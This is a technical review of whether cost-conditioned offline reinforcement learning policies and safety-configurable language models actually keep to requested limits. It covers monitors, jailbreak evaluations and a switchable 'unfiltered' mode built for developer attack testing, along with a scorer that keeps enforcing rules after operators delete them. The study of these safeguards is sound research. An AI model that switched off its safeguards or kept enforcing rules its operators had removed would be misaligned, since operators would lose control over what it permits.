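The scores show the pattern one would expect from such a choice. In that comparison, CDT's cost was between 0.94 and 1.00 on ten tasks and between 1.01 and 1.24 on none. A policy that matched its requested cost would have costs on both sides of the limit. RCDT's results in the other comparison have a similar gap, with nine tasks between 0.95 and 0.99 and none between 1.00 and 1.18. Bai and colleagues do not describe choosing configurations this way, and RCDT's cost penalty could push costs down, so the gap there only suggests such a choice.

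Someone also has to choose the target return. Hu and colleagues write that setting targets for earlier conditional transformers took extensive trial and error. In their own test of new limits, they adjusted the target return along with each limit. The scores therefore depend on both the policy and someone's knowledge of which return to request.

In *GAS*, Liu and colleagues fixed the cost limit at 20 per cent of the maximum and varied the requested return. With relabelled targets, their method stayed within the limit as the requested return rose, but a version without them was safe only within a narrow range of requested returns. A hospital that could not run trials could not find that range before the first delivery.

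### Measurements that would test the claim

The most direct test is to plot the realised cost against the requested cost, one limit at a time, with the settings and the rule for choosing the return target fixed in advance. The CDT paper reports a version of this test on its original tasks. Liu and colleagues ran the test at nine limits, from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum cost. CDT exceeded some of them, mainly those below 30 per cent, and became too cautious as the limit rose, while GAS stayed below all nine. Hu and colleagues also plotted cost against the request and found that CDT exceeded the limit on two Button tasks.

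*CORMA* extends the test to several limits at once, such as limits on collisions, driving too fast and driving too slowly. Its score is the highest of the normalised costs, so a good result on one constraint cannot offset a bad result on another. A version of CDT adapted to several limits scored above 1 on nine of ten tasks, with scores up to 1.91. In a test on a circling drone, violations by methods other than CORMA grew as the combination of limits moved further from those seen in training. Taking the highest value over the three DSRL limits instead of the average would be an equally simple change to the standard score.

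The relevant figures for single episodes are the share over the limit and the cost of the worst ones. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) measured the average cost of the worst fifth of episodes on six DSRL tasks, using 50 episodes and five seeds. But they used CDT only as a reference point and rescaled the results so that its cost was zero, so their graphs can show whether another method's worst episodes are worse than CDT's, but not whether CDT's are within any limit.

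None of these comparisons includes the share of episodes over the limit among its main results, although calculating it would need no extra trials. Hu and colleagues already ran 20 episodes for each of three seeds. If all 60 stayed within the limit, they would just pass the 59-episode test for per-episode compliance described earlier, but only on average over the three policies. Testing the single policy that an operator installs would require all 59 episodes to come from that policy.

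## Can cost estimates, planning or run-time checks make the limit hold?

Cost estimates and planning usually lower a policy's average cost, and with most of these methods the operator can still change the limit without retraining. Neither guarantees that a particular delivery will stay within the limit. A run-time monitor can guarantee this if it measures cost correctly and always has a safe way to stop, but the guarantee then comes from the monitor, not from the network's response to the requested cost.

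### A penalty on estimated cost

A cost critic is a second network that estimates the future cost of taking an action in a state. It learns from single recorded steps. If a step cost c and led from state s to state s′, training moves the estimate Q_C(s, a) towards

$$c + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a'),$$

where a′ is the action the policy would take next. The discount γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 gives later costs less weight. Recorded steps with different outcomes all pull on the same estimate, so it settles near their average. In the example with two roads, that is 4 seconds for the shortcut and 2 for the detour. The 100 deliveries that a trolley trapped count towards the 4, whereas a policy that conditions on a cost of 0 ignores them. ESPER gets a similar average by grouping whole episodes.

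RCDT, the method proposed in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds such a critic to CDT's training. Its loss comes to

$$\mathbb E\bigl[-W(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\bigr] \;-\; w\,\mathbb E\bigl[Q_R(s_t,\hat a_t)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[Q_C(s_t,\hat a_t)\bigr],$$

where o_t is CDT's usual input and â_t is the action that the policy itself proposes. The first term is the likelihood loss, with a weight W(τ) that favours episodes with high returns and low costs. Q_R is a critic for return, and w is its fixed weight. The last term puts a price λ on estimated cost, and training adjusts the price by

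$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(\lambda + 0.0003\,(\hat J_C - \kappa_{\text{ref}}),\ 0\bigr),$$

where Ĵ_C is the critic's average estimate over a sample of recorded steps.

This is the Lagrangian update, except that the reference limit κ_ref is a constant the engineer sets before training. Bai and colleagues set it to 10 in every experiment and tested the policies at limits from 10 to 80. Because the operator's limit is still only an input, the policy can still adapt zero-shot, but nothing in the loss compares the estimated cost with the requested limit. The Lagrange multiplier is the same for an episode labelled 5 as for one labelled 50.

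Ĵ_C is the remaining cost averaged over steps from all parts of an episode, so the reference limit is also not quite a limit on an episode's total cost. Late steps have little cost remaining, which lowers the average. If an episode costs 20 in total and the cost builds up evenly, the average is only about 10.

The two roads show how much depends on the price. All the recorded deliveries that cost 0 used the shortcut. Leaving out the weights and the return critic, the loss for a request of 0 is therefore

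$$-\log p + \lambda\,\bigl(4p + 2(1-p)\bigr),$$

where p is the probability of taking the shortcut. The minimum is at p = 1/(2λ), or at p = 1 if λ is below a half. At a price of 1 the robot takes the shortcut half the time, and at a price of 5 it does so on one delivery in ten. But with a reference limit of 10, the price would fall to zero, because both roads average less than 10 seconds, and the robot would take the shortcut every time. With a reference limit of 2.5, and counting only requests for 0, the price would settle at 2, at which the robot takes the shortcut on one delivery in four and averages 2.5 seconds. The critic has the right averages in both cases, but whether they change the robot's behaviour depends on a constant that the operator never sees.

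### What the penalty contributes

Bai and colleagues tested the parts of RCDT on three simulated robots with speed limits. The table gives the average return and normalised cost.

| Version | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 63, cost 0.30 | 61, cost 0.22 | 79, cost 0.03 |
| With weights and return critic | 68, cost 0.82 | 80, cost 0.54 | 80, cost 0.08 |
| With weights and cost penalty | 66, cost 0.49 | 77, cost 0.52 | 78, cost 0.01 |
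| With return critic and cost penalty | 67, cost 0.76 | 79, cost 0.78 | 79, cost 0.04 |
| With all three (RCDT) | 68, cost 0.46 | 80, cost 0.45 | 80, cost 0.01 |

Adding the penalty to the weights and the return critic lowered the cost on all three tasks without lowering the return, so the penalty seems to offset some of the extra cost of pursuing higher returns. But every version was already within the limit, and plain CDT had the lowest cost on two of the three tasks, so the experiment cannot show that the penalty turns a violation into compliance. CarPush2 would have been a better test, because CDT's cost there was 2.22 and RCDT's was 0.98. No version used the penalty alone.

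*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* does include that comparison, for a similar method called QPT. Its loss also subtracts estimated return and adds estimated cost, but with fixed weights instead of an adaptive one. On a driving task, adding only the cost penalty to a policy trained on relabelled data cut the normalised cost from 0.94 to 0.14 and left the return about the same. On Hopper it cut the cost from 0.65 to 0.22, but the return fell from 54 to 15, so the penalty can also stop the robot from doing its task.

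### Where the critic's errors enter

A critic is least reliable for actions missing from the data, and a policy that minimises estimated cost will favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. QPT makes this worse by training two cost critics and using the lower of their estimates as the target. Taking the lower estimate is a standard precaution against optimism when estimating returns, but it is optimistic when estimating costs, where the higher estimate would be the cautious choice. If the true cost is 10 and each critic has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, the lower estimate averages about 8.3.

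The critics in RCDT and QPT also receive only the state and the action, not the request. A robot leaving the depot might go on to spend 5 or 40 seconds in the zone, depending on which the operator requested. The critic gives a single number for leaving the depot, which blends the two outcomes.

Constraint-conditioned actor-critic, a method from 2025, avoids this in principle by giving the limit to both the policy (the actor) and the critic as an input, so it can adapt to new limits without retraining. Liu and colleagues tested it for *GAS*. On the eight Bullet tasks, its normalised cost averaged 1.31 under tight limits and 0.65 under loose ones. Across these and four circling tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, it exceeded the tight limits on seven of 12. These are a competitor's measurements, but they suggest that giving the critic the limit is not enough to make its estimates accurate.

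### Filtering actions with the critic

QPT uses its critics again at run time, when a program compares an estimated cost with the operator's limit for the first time. At each step the policy proposes 50 actions, all conditioned on the same cost-to-go but on slightly different returns-to-go. The program discards every action whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest estimated return from the rest. The published algorithm has no rule for when all 50 exceed the budget.

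The limit stays fully adjustable, but the filter depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose all 50 actions would really use 12 seconds, the budget is 10, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2. Each action then has a 16 per cent chance of passing. If the errors were independent, at least one action would pass almost every time. The critic makes similar errors on similar actions, so the effect is weaker in practice, but having more candidates still makes it more likely that an over-budget action passes.

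Discounting causes another error, because the critic gives later costs less weight while the countdown subtracts them at full value. With a discount of 0.99, ten seconds of cost spread evenly over the next 100 steps is estimated at 6.3 seconds, so the filter would accept it with only seven seconds left.

In the experiments, the filter mainly raised returns. Adding it to a policy already trained with both critics lowered the cost from 0.84 to 0.81 on the driving task and from 0.51 to 0.45 on Hopper, while Hopper's return rose from 69 to 88. The method comes with a theorem, but it assumes near-determinism and that the penalty makes low-cost actions more likely, which is what the theorem should prove. It also compares the policy's cost with an optimal policy's cost, not with the limit.

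Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) also adds a run-time wrapper to Q-learning. In the *GAS* comparison, its normalised cost on the Bullet tasks averaged 0.69 under tight limits and 0.75 under loose ones, so its cost rose nearly in proportion to the limit. CAPS still exceeded the tight limits on four of the 12 tasks.

Wang and Zhou instead use value estimates before training. Their Constrained Q-learning Decision Transformer uses learned value functions to relabel the recorded episodes, so that the policy can combine good parts of different episodes. The limit remains an input, and nothing checks it at run time. Liu and colleagues call the method extremely inefficient because it has to train many policies under each constraint.

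### A return target that fits the budget

Many of CDT's violations start with a return target that is too high for the cost limit. In *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues tested CDT on PointButton1 with four return targets and four cost limits. The realised cost changed a lot with the return target but only a little with the cost limit.

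CoPDT chooses the return target itself instead of leaving it to the operator. A network learns the distribution of returns-to-go in the data for each state and cost-to-go. At each step, the program samples returns from this distribution for the current state and remaining budget, and requests one near the top of the sample, moving lower as the budget runs down. (The printed formula for this has a minimum where the described behaviour needs a maximum.) A robot with all ten seconds left would aim for nearly the best return on record, and a robot with one second left for a more ordinary one.

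Across 26 tasks, tested at limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80, average cost exceeded the limit on 10 tasks with CoPDT and 19 with CDT. CoPDT had a lower mean normalised cost than CDT (1.11 against 2.19), but also a lower mean return (40 against 56). An engineer can make the policy more cautious without retraining it by changing how far down the sample it chooses, though finding the right setting takes trials.

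CoPDT removes a conflict between the two targets, but it doesn't check whether the cost target will be met. It also doesn't correct for luck. The recorded returns for a cost of 0 come from the 400 lucky shortcuts, so the program would pair a request for a cost of 0 with a return that only a lucky shortcut can achieve.

### Planning within a changing budget

A planner works out a whole course of action before each move. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a planner, TREBI, for cases such as online advertising, where each customer sets a different budget. TREBI uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. The model learns from recorded trajectories.

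For each decision, the program starts with a trajectory of pure noise and fixes its first state to the robot's current state. At every denoising step, it nudges the trajectory towards a higher estimated return. If the trajectory's estimated cost is over the remaining budget, the program also nudges it towards a lower cost. The robot then carries out the first action of the plan. The program subtracts that action's cost from the budget, rescales what remains to match the discount, and plans again. The diffusion model never receives the budget during training, so the operator can change the budget at any time.

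In theory, the planner filters. With p_β(τ) for the probability of a trajectory under the old controllers, b for the budget and α for the weight on return, the ideal distribution of plans is

$$q_b(\tau) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} p_\beta(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)} & \text{if } C(\tau)\le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every plan from this distribution is within budget, which is why Lin and colleagues describe the constraint as strict and not just an average. An abrupt drop to zero would disrupt the denoising, so the program maximises R(τ) − n·max(C(τ) − b, 0) instead. This penalises an over-budget plan but does not reject it. A larger n makes the penalty stricter, but at n = 10,000 both safety and return got worse in a test on a swinging pendulum.

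The paper's bound on the cost of a single trajectory holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$C(\tau) \;\le\; b + \sum_t \frac{\gamma^t K}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}} .$$

N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s in the data, and K is a constant that depends on δ and on how noisy the costs are. If K and γ are both 1 and every step of a 100-step delivery appears 100 times in the data, the bound allows ten seconds more than the budget. Reducing the excess to one second takes 10,000 examples of every step. In a real hospital, where positions and speeds are continuous, hardly any step repeats exactly.

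The bound applies to trajectories drawn from the ideal distribution of *plans*. In a deterministic environment, the robot's real trajectory can match its plan, but a trolley in the corridor can make the two differ. For a budget of 0, every plan that survives the filter takes the shortcut and finds the corridor clear. The robot has no control over whether the corridor is clear, and on one delivery in five it waits 20 seconds. If α is zero, the first action of an ideal plan has the same probabilities as in a policy that imitates only the recorded episodes with a cost of at most b. This form of planning therefore also favours actions that met the budget only by luck.

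Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is not strictly equivalent to the original problem when outcomes are random, but argue that keeping plans close to the recorded behaviour controls the difference. The ideal distribution exists only if the share of recorded episodes within budget is at least e^(−ε), where ε limits how far plans may depart from the recorded behaviour. If 5 per cent of episodes are within budget, ε must be at least 3. For 100-step episodes, the randomness term in their bound on return is then 12 times the largest possible error, which makes the bound uninformative.

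Lin and colleagues also tested TREBI for ten days on a live advertising platform, where it bid for advertisers who each set a minimum return on investment. In a sample of 29,660 advertisers, TREBI violated the constraint in 14.69 per cent of trajectories. The four other methods did so in 18.66 to 22.94 per cent and earned the platform less, though two of them were at a disadvantage because they had trained for a single average budget. The test is evidence that planning helps, and it measures violations in single episodes instead of an average. But violating the constraint in about one trajectory in seven is far from the strict constraint in the theory.

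### Adjusting the request at deployment

*Safe-CDT* keeps a trained CDT and changes the targets it is given in a new environment. It estimates how often the policy achieves a given target using the Wilson score, which puts a margin of error around a success rate. For example, if a robot meets a target in 18 of 20 trials, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate starts at 70 per cent. With 180 of 200, the interval starts at 85 per cent. A scheduler can use the lower end to decide whether a target is realistic, so that a few early successes do not count for too much.

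The method also reweights according to cost and fine-tunes a small set of added weights, so it is only partly zero-shot. On its main pair of environments, its mean cost was 8.56 with a budget of 30, and its violation rate was the lowest of the methods compared. With that mean alone, up to 28 per cent of episodes could still exceed the budget. On other pairs of environments, safety varied.

Han, Kim and Lee's *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* leaves the policy's weights unchanged and alters the history it reads. The policy is used with a learned model of the environment to simulate many episodes. The program then picks a segment that stays within familiar states and places it before the real episode as an example for the policy to continue. On 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this lowered CDT's average normalised cost from 1.18 to 0.895.

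Two other results make this less impressive. For an ordinary Decision Transformer, the average cost fell from 1.24 to 1.03, but the failure rate fell only from 89.3 to 87.2 per cent. Choosing segments at random produced more than half of that reduction in cost. The method treats familiar behaviour as safe, which is a poor assumption if the old controllers regularly drove through the restricted zone.

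### Testing 300 deliveries

An engineer can test per-episode compliance without knowing anything about how the policy works. As mentioned earlier, about 300 deliveries in a row without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean run would be only

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049 .$$

More generally, n episodes without a violation put the violation rate below roughly 3/n. If one delivery exceeds the limit, reaching the same conclusion takes 473 deliveries with no other violation.

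The result holds only for the limit and the environment tested, so it doesn't cover the same limit in another wing of the hospital, and a result from a simulator applies only to that simulator. To be 95 per cent confident about five limits at once, the engineer would need 459 deliveries in a row without a violation at each limit, or 2,295 in all.

The deliveries also have to be independent, and three hundred trips on one quiet night may not be, because the corridor may be empty for all of them. As with the benchmark scores, the engineer has to fix the policy and its return target before seeing any results. The test counts violations but does not measure how long they last, so a rare failure could still be a very long one.

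### A monitor with a verified fallback

A monitor can enforce the limit without trusting the policy. It needs a fallback, a simple controller that brings the robot to a safe stop outside the zone, and a verified upper bound F(s) on the cost of doing so from any state s. Before each step, the monitor considers every cost c and next state s′ that the proposed action could lead to. With B for the remaining budget, it allows the action only if

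$$B - c \;\ge\; F(s')$$

in every case. Otherwise the fallback takes over for good.

If the robot starts with a budget of at least F(s), this rule keeps every episode within the limit, because each step that the monitor allows leaves enough budget for the fallback to finish. The argument does not depend on what the network outputs.

Suppose the limit is ten seconds and the robot drives straight into the zone. The fallback takes one second to turn the robot round, then as long to drive out as the robot took to drive in.

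| Seconds in the zone | Budget left | Fallback needs | After one more second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 left, 4 needed | continue |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 left, 5 needed | continue |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 left, 6 needed | switch to the fallback |

The robot leaves the zone after nine seconds. A monitor that waited until the budget reached zero would switch after ten seconds, when the robot was still eleven seconds from the exit, so the robot would leave after 21 seconds.

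The limit is a number in the monitor's rule, so the operator can change it freely. If a limit is too low for even the fallback to meet, the monitor can refuse to start, which CDT cannot do. If a trolley can trap the robot for 20 seconds, the monitor blocks the shortcut for every limit below 20 seconds, however often the corridor has been clear. This is necessary to keep every episode within the limit, although the same shortcut would easily satisfy an *average* limit of ten seconds.

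The guarantee now depends on the monitor. The guarantee fails if the sensor that counts seconds in the zone is faulty, if the monitor receives the cost only at the end of the day, or if F leaves out something that can happen, such as a second trolley. The policy only determines how much useful work the robot does and how often the fallback interrupts it. Conditioning on the limit still helps, since a policy that keeps to its budget will seldom need the fallback.

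FISOR, a method for hard constraints, also uses a set of safe states, but it learns the set from data. It looks for the largest region supported by the data in which the robot can avoid all violations, and trains a diffusion policy with different aims inside and outside that region. Xue and colleagues note that FISOR does not support conditioning on a budget. In the *GAS* comparison on the eight Bullet tasks, its average return was 36 and its average normalised cost was 0.03 under both tight and loose limits. A hospital that permits ten seconds in the zone would not benefit from that allowance, and if every route to the door crosses the zone, no delivery satisfies the hard constraint. A learned region also does not carry the same assurance as a verified one. On four circling tasks in Bai and colleagues' comparison, FISOR's cost was between 10.5 and 18 times the limit.

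## Do language models given a safety setting face the same problems?

Language models face most of the same problems. In tests, they follow a safety setting less well when it is unfamiliar or conflicts with another request, much as cost-conditioned robots do. The exception is luck, which has little effect while a model writes a single reply but should matter again once users, tools or unreliable graders affect the outcome.

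A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Developers usually decide during training what it should refuse. In the methods below, the model instead receives that decision as an input, which can be a score, a control token or a written policy placed before the user's text. A hospital could then let one model explain lethal doses to pharmacists but not to visitors.

### Good and bad tokens

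In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used a method they liken to Decision Transformer's. They scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity with a classifier, then put a "good" marker before each sentence that scored below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict the next token as usual. At run time, the text starts with the "good" marker.

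Average toxicity over 4,096 unprompted samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. The model had only 124 million parameters. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the samples, so any toxic sentence it missed was treated as non-toxic in both steps. The researchers also chose the threshold partly from the samples' scores. The test used only the "good" setting, which the model had seen in training, so it gives no evidence about new settings.

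*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses the label as a warning. The method inserts a special token throughout unsafe training text, and at run time a search avoids continuations in which the model predicts that token. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that starting such training midway through pretraining gave the safest ordinary generation, while starting at the beginning worked best with the search.

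A request can reduce toxic output without mentioning safety. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), asking for text from Wikipedia's web address did this, especially in a model that had seen web addresses during training.

### Scores and secret strings

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, let the user request scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model first learns to predict replies from the prompt and their scores. It then trains on pairs of replies, favouring the one with the higher weighted total. A quality that the user did not specify adds its own score p to that total. A requested quality adds

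$$-\lambda\,|p-c| ,$$

where c is the requested score and λ a weight. This is an exact request, not a limit. If the user asks for a harmlessness of 3, replies that score 1 and 5 get the same penalty.

On 200 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, GPT-4 rated the model's harmlessness at 7.30 out of 10 when it was set to maximum harmlessness and 3.37 when it was set to maximum helpfulness. On a separate test of helpfulness, the model scored 4.09 with the harmlessness setting and 7.11 with the helpfulness setting. The paper's best overall average, 7.69, takes each quality's score from the run set to favor that quality. With any single setting, the average was between 5.92 and 6.71, no better than the strongest conventional method trained on the same data. To reach 7.69, an operator would have to know in advance what kind of prompt was coming.

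In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) assigned a random string to each of three modes: constructive and safe, unfiltered (for the developer's own attack tests), and refusal. They had the base model reply in every mode to each of about 11,000 English prompts, then trained it on those replies with the matching string in its instructions. Every prompt therefore appears with every setting, which would be impossible in a log of robot deliveries.

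The model produced the requested kind of reply 95.8 per cent of the time in constructive mode, 67.8 per cent in unfiltered mode and 88.6 per cent in refusal mode. Many of the errors in unfiltered mode were safe answers to harmless questions. The dangerous error, an unfiltered reply in constructive mode, occurred in 0.6 per cent of cases overall and 3 per cent of jailbreaks.

Si and colleagues also tried strings the model had never seen, using a version trained in English and Chinese. The score runs from 0 to 100, with half credit for a refusal.

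| Instructions | English average | English jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct string | 97.45 | 94.30 |
| None | 93.97 | 87.40 |
| Random string | 90.83 | 83.35 |

Si and colleagues describe this as falling back to a safe mode, and even the lowest average is well above the original model's 78.29. Still, an unrecognised setting was worse than no setting. The strings also are not points on a scale, so this result cannot show what a model does with a value between or beyond those in training.

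### Policies the model has not seen

Written policies are a better test of that, because a new policy has a meaning the model could work out. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on 122,000 pairs of replies, each with a policy that allowed some categories of risky content and forbade others. The error score used to build the pairs gives a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for not answering and a small one for allowed risks. The model first learned to imitate the better reply in each pair, then to prefer it to the worse one.

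They left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of training, then tested eight policies on 3,200 prompts. Three of the policies involved those categories. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives percentages of all replies; the rest were unhelpful, mostly refusals.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Familiar policies: helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Unfamiliar policies: helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
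|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no special training | 23.7 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| First stage only | 47.5 | 17.2 | 40.4 | 15.8 |
| Both stages | 52.0 | 5.2 | 42.8 | 8.0 |
| Both stages, then checks its own reply | 45.5 | 3.0 | 36.6 | 4.0 |

Training with only the first stage is the closest to CDT's training, and neither penalizes the model for breaking the limit. Adding the second stage cut unsafe replies by more than two-thirds on familiar policies. This is evidence that imitation alone is a weak way to teach a model to obey its setting.

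The fully trained model was less helpful and more often unsafe on unfamiliar policies than on familiar ones. Unfamiliarity may not be the whole reason, since the model without special training also did worse on those policies, even though all eight were new to it. The special training made the model answer far more often, but about 16 per cent of helpful replies to unfamiliar policies were unsafe with or without it.

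Zhang and colleagues also had people judge 200 replies under five policies written by specialists, such as one for a game developer that allows blood but not severed limbs. They rated 77 per cent of the replies helpful and safe, and 8 per cent helpful but unsafe. These figures count single replies, so they are closer to per-episode compliance than the average costs in robot benchmarks are.

A stricter policy should make a model stricter. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, tested this for models that score text instead of writing it. They had a language model write guidelines that forbade more and more kinds of content, and found that the share of conversations a classifier flagged did not rise steadily. Some guidelines were not written as intended, so the researchers kept only pairs whose order of strictness passed a statistical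 test. Their scorer, trained on such pairs, gave the same reply a lower safety score under the stricter guideline 78 per cent of the time on one dataset and 65 per cent on another, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Their scorer also kept applying rules after the operator had removed them. With the full policy, it flagged 84 per cent of replies that broke one rule. It still flagged 72 per cent of those replies when the rule was deleted, and 14 per cent when the rule was replaced with explicit permission. This error is on the cautious side, but an operator who relaxes a policy by deleting a line may see little change.

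*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of unfamiliar policies. A model reads a conversation and a policy and must list every rule that the conversation breaks. At the first level, the rules are independent. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in an invented framework with its own concepts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's list was completely correct. OpenAI trained the second model in the table, gpt-oss-safeguard, to apply rules supplied by developers, according to *PAM* (2025).

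| Model and task | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The policies also get longer, from 16 rules on average to 33, which could explain some of the decline. Judging one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, removes most of that difficulty. Under those conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard's performance recovered at the second level, but both models still did badly on invented frameworks, so novelty seems to be a separate problem. Requiring a completely correct list is a harsh standard, though, because a model that judged each of 33 rules correctly 94 per cent of the time,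 independently, would get the whole list right in only 13 per cent of cases.

Training on more policies helps mainly on similar policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised a small classifier's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but raised its scores on two others only slightly. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers that reason before answering did 3 to 4 per cent better on custom policies.

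### No trolleys inside a reply

When a language model chooses a token, the next state is always the existing text plus that token. Any randomness comes from the model's choice, whereas a robot entering a corridor may or may not find a trolley there. The predictable next state simplifies the earlier bound from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Under that bound, a trained network's success rate differs from the ideal imitating policy's by at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the network's excess loss and M is the mismatch between the states the ideal policy reaches and those in the recorded successes.

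Suppose a robot always takes the shortcut, encounters a trolley on 20 per cent of deliveries and still meets its limit on a tenth of those. Trolleys then appear in only 2.4 per cent of the recorded successes, so M is 8.2. The network has to deal with trolleys about eight times as often as they appear in its training examples.

The proof starts from the excess loss, which measures how much the network's choices differ from the ideal ones along recorded successes. Measuring this difference along the ideal policy's episodes instead can increase it by at most a factor of M. The result limits how much the probability of any event, including success, can differ between the network's policy and the ideal one.

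Russo points out that M is 1 for text. The ideal model writes each reply exactly as often as it occurs among the recorded successes, because there is no luck to reproduce. If the grader is also reliable, all those replies meet the request, so the formula limits the rate of violations itself.

This is strictly true only for a single prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90 per cent of recorded replies succeeding, and half are hard, with 10 per cent succeeding. Hard prompts supply a tenth of the successes but half of the real questions, so M is 5. Using the same number of successful replies for every prompt brings M back to 1. Si and colleagues' data come close to this balance, with one reply per prompt in each mode.

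Even with M at 1, the excess loss has to be tiny. For a reply of 500 tokens, an excess loss of 0.00001 per token allows a violation rate of 5 per cent, and 0.001 per token allows 50 per cent. The bound also assumes that prompts and settings at run time resemble those in training. For a policy with no recorded successes, coverage is zero and the model has to generalise. It has more relevant training than a robot given an unfamiliar number, since the words of a new policy probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. That may be why held-out categories such as weapons caused a moderate decline and invented concepts a severe one.

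### Where chance comes back

Once a model acts over several turns, the next state also depends on the user's replies and the tools' outputs. Suppose an office assistant must clear old files without losing data, and 80 per cent of the files have a copy elsewhere. Half the recorded assistants made a backup first, and half deleted the file without one. A model trained to imitate the episodes in which no data was lost would delete without a backup four times in nine, and lose data on 9 per cent of files. If the request also asked for speed, and only the assistants that skipped the backup were quick, the model would never make a backup and would lose data on 20 per cent of files.

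This is an inference from the robot examples, not a measured result. The safety tests above grade single replies or fixed transcripts, so they cannot detect the problem.

When graders are unreliable, chance affects how single replies are labelled too. If 900 of 1,000 replies to jailbreak prompts are harmful, a grader that passes 95 per cent of harmless replies and 10 per cent of harmful ones will label 95 harmless and 90 harmful replies "good". Nearly half the replies labelled "good" are then harmful. Russo's theory covers such labels by treating the grader's verdict as the outcome. M stays at 1, but the guarantee then applies to passing the grader rather than to being safe.

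Collecting more replies of the same kind would not change that proportion, but better grading would. Si and colleagues found that a single classifier sometimes misjudged replies, and used a majority vote of three in some tests. If three graders like the one above made independent mistakes, a majority vote would cut the harmful share of "good" examples from 49 to 20 per cent. Classifiers trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.
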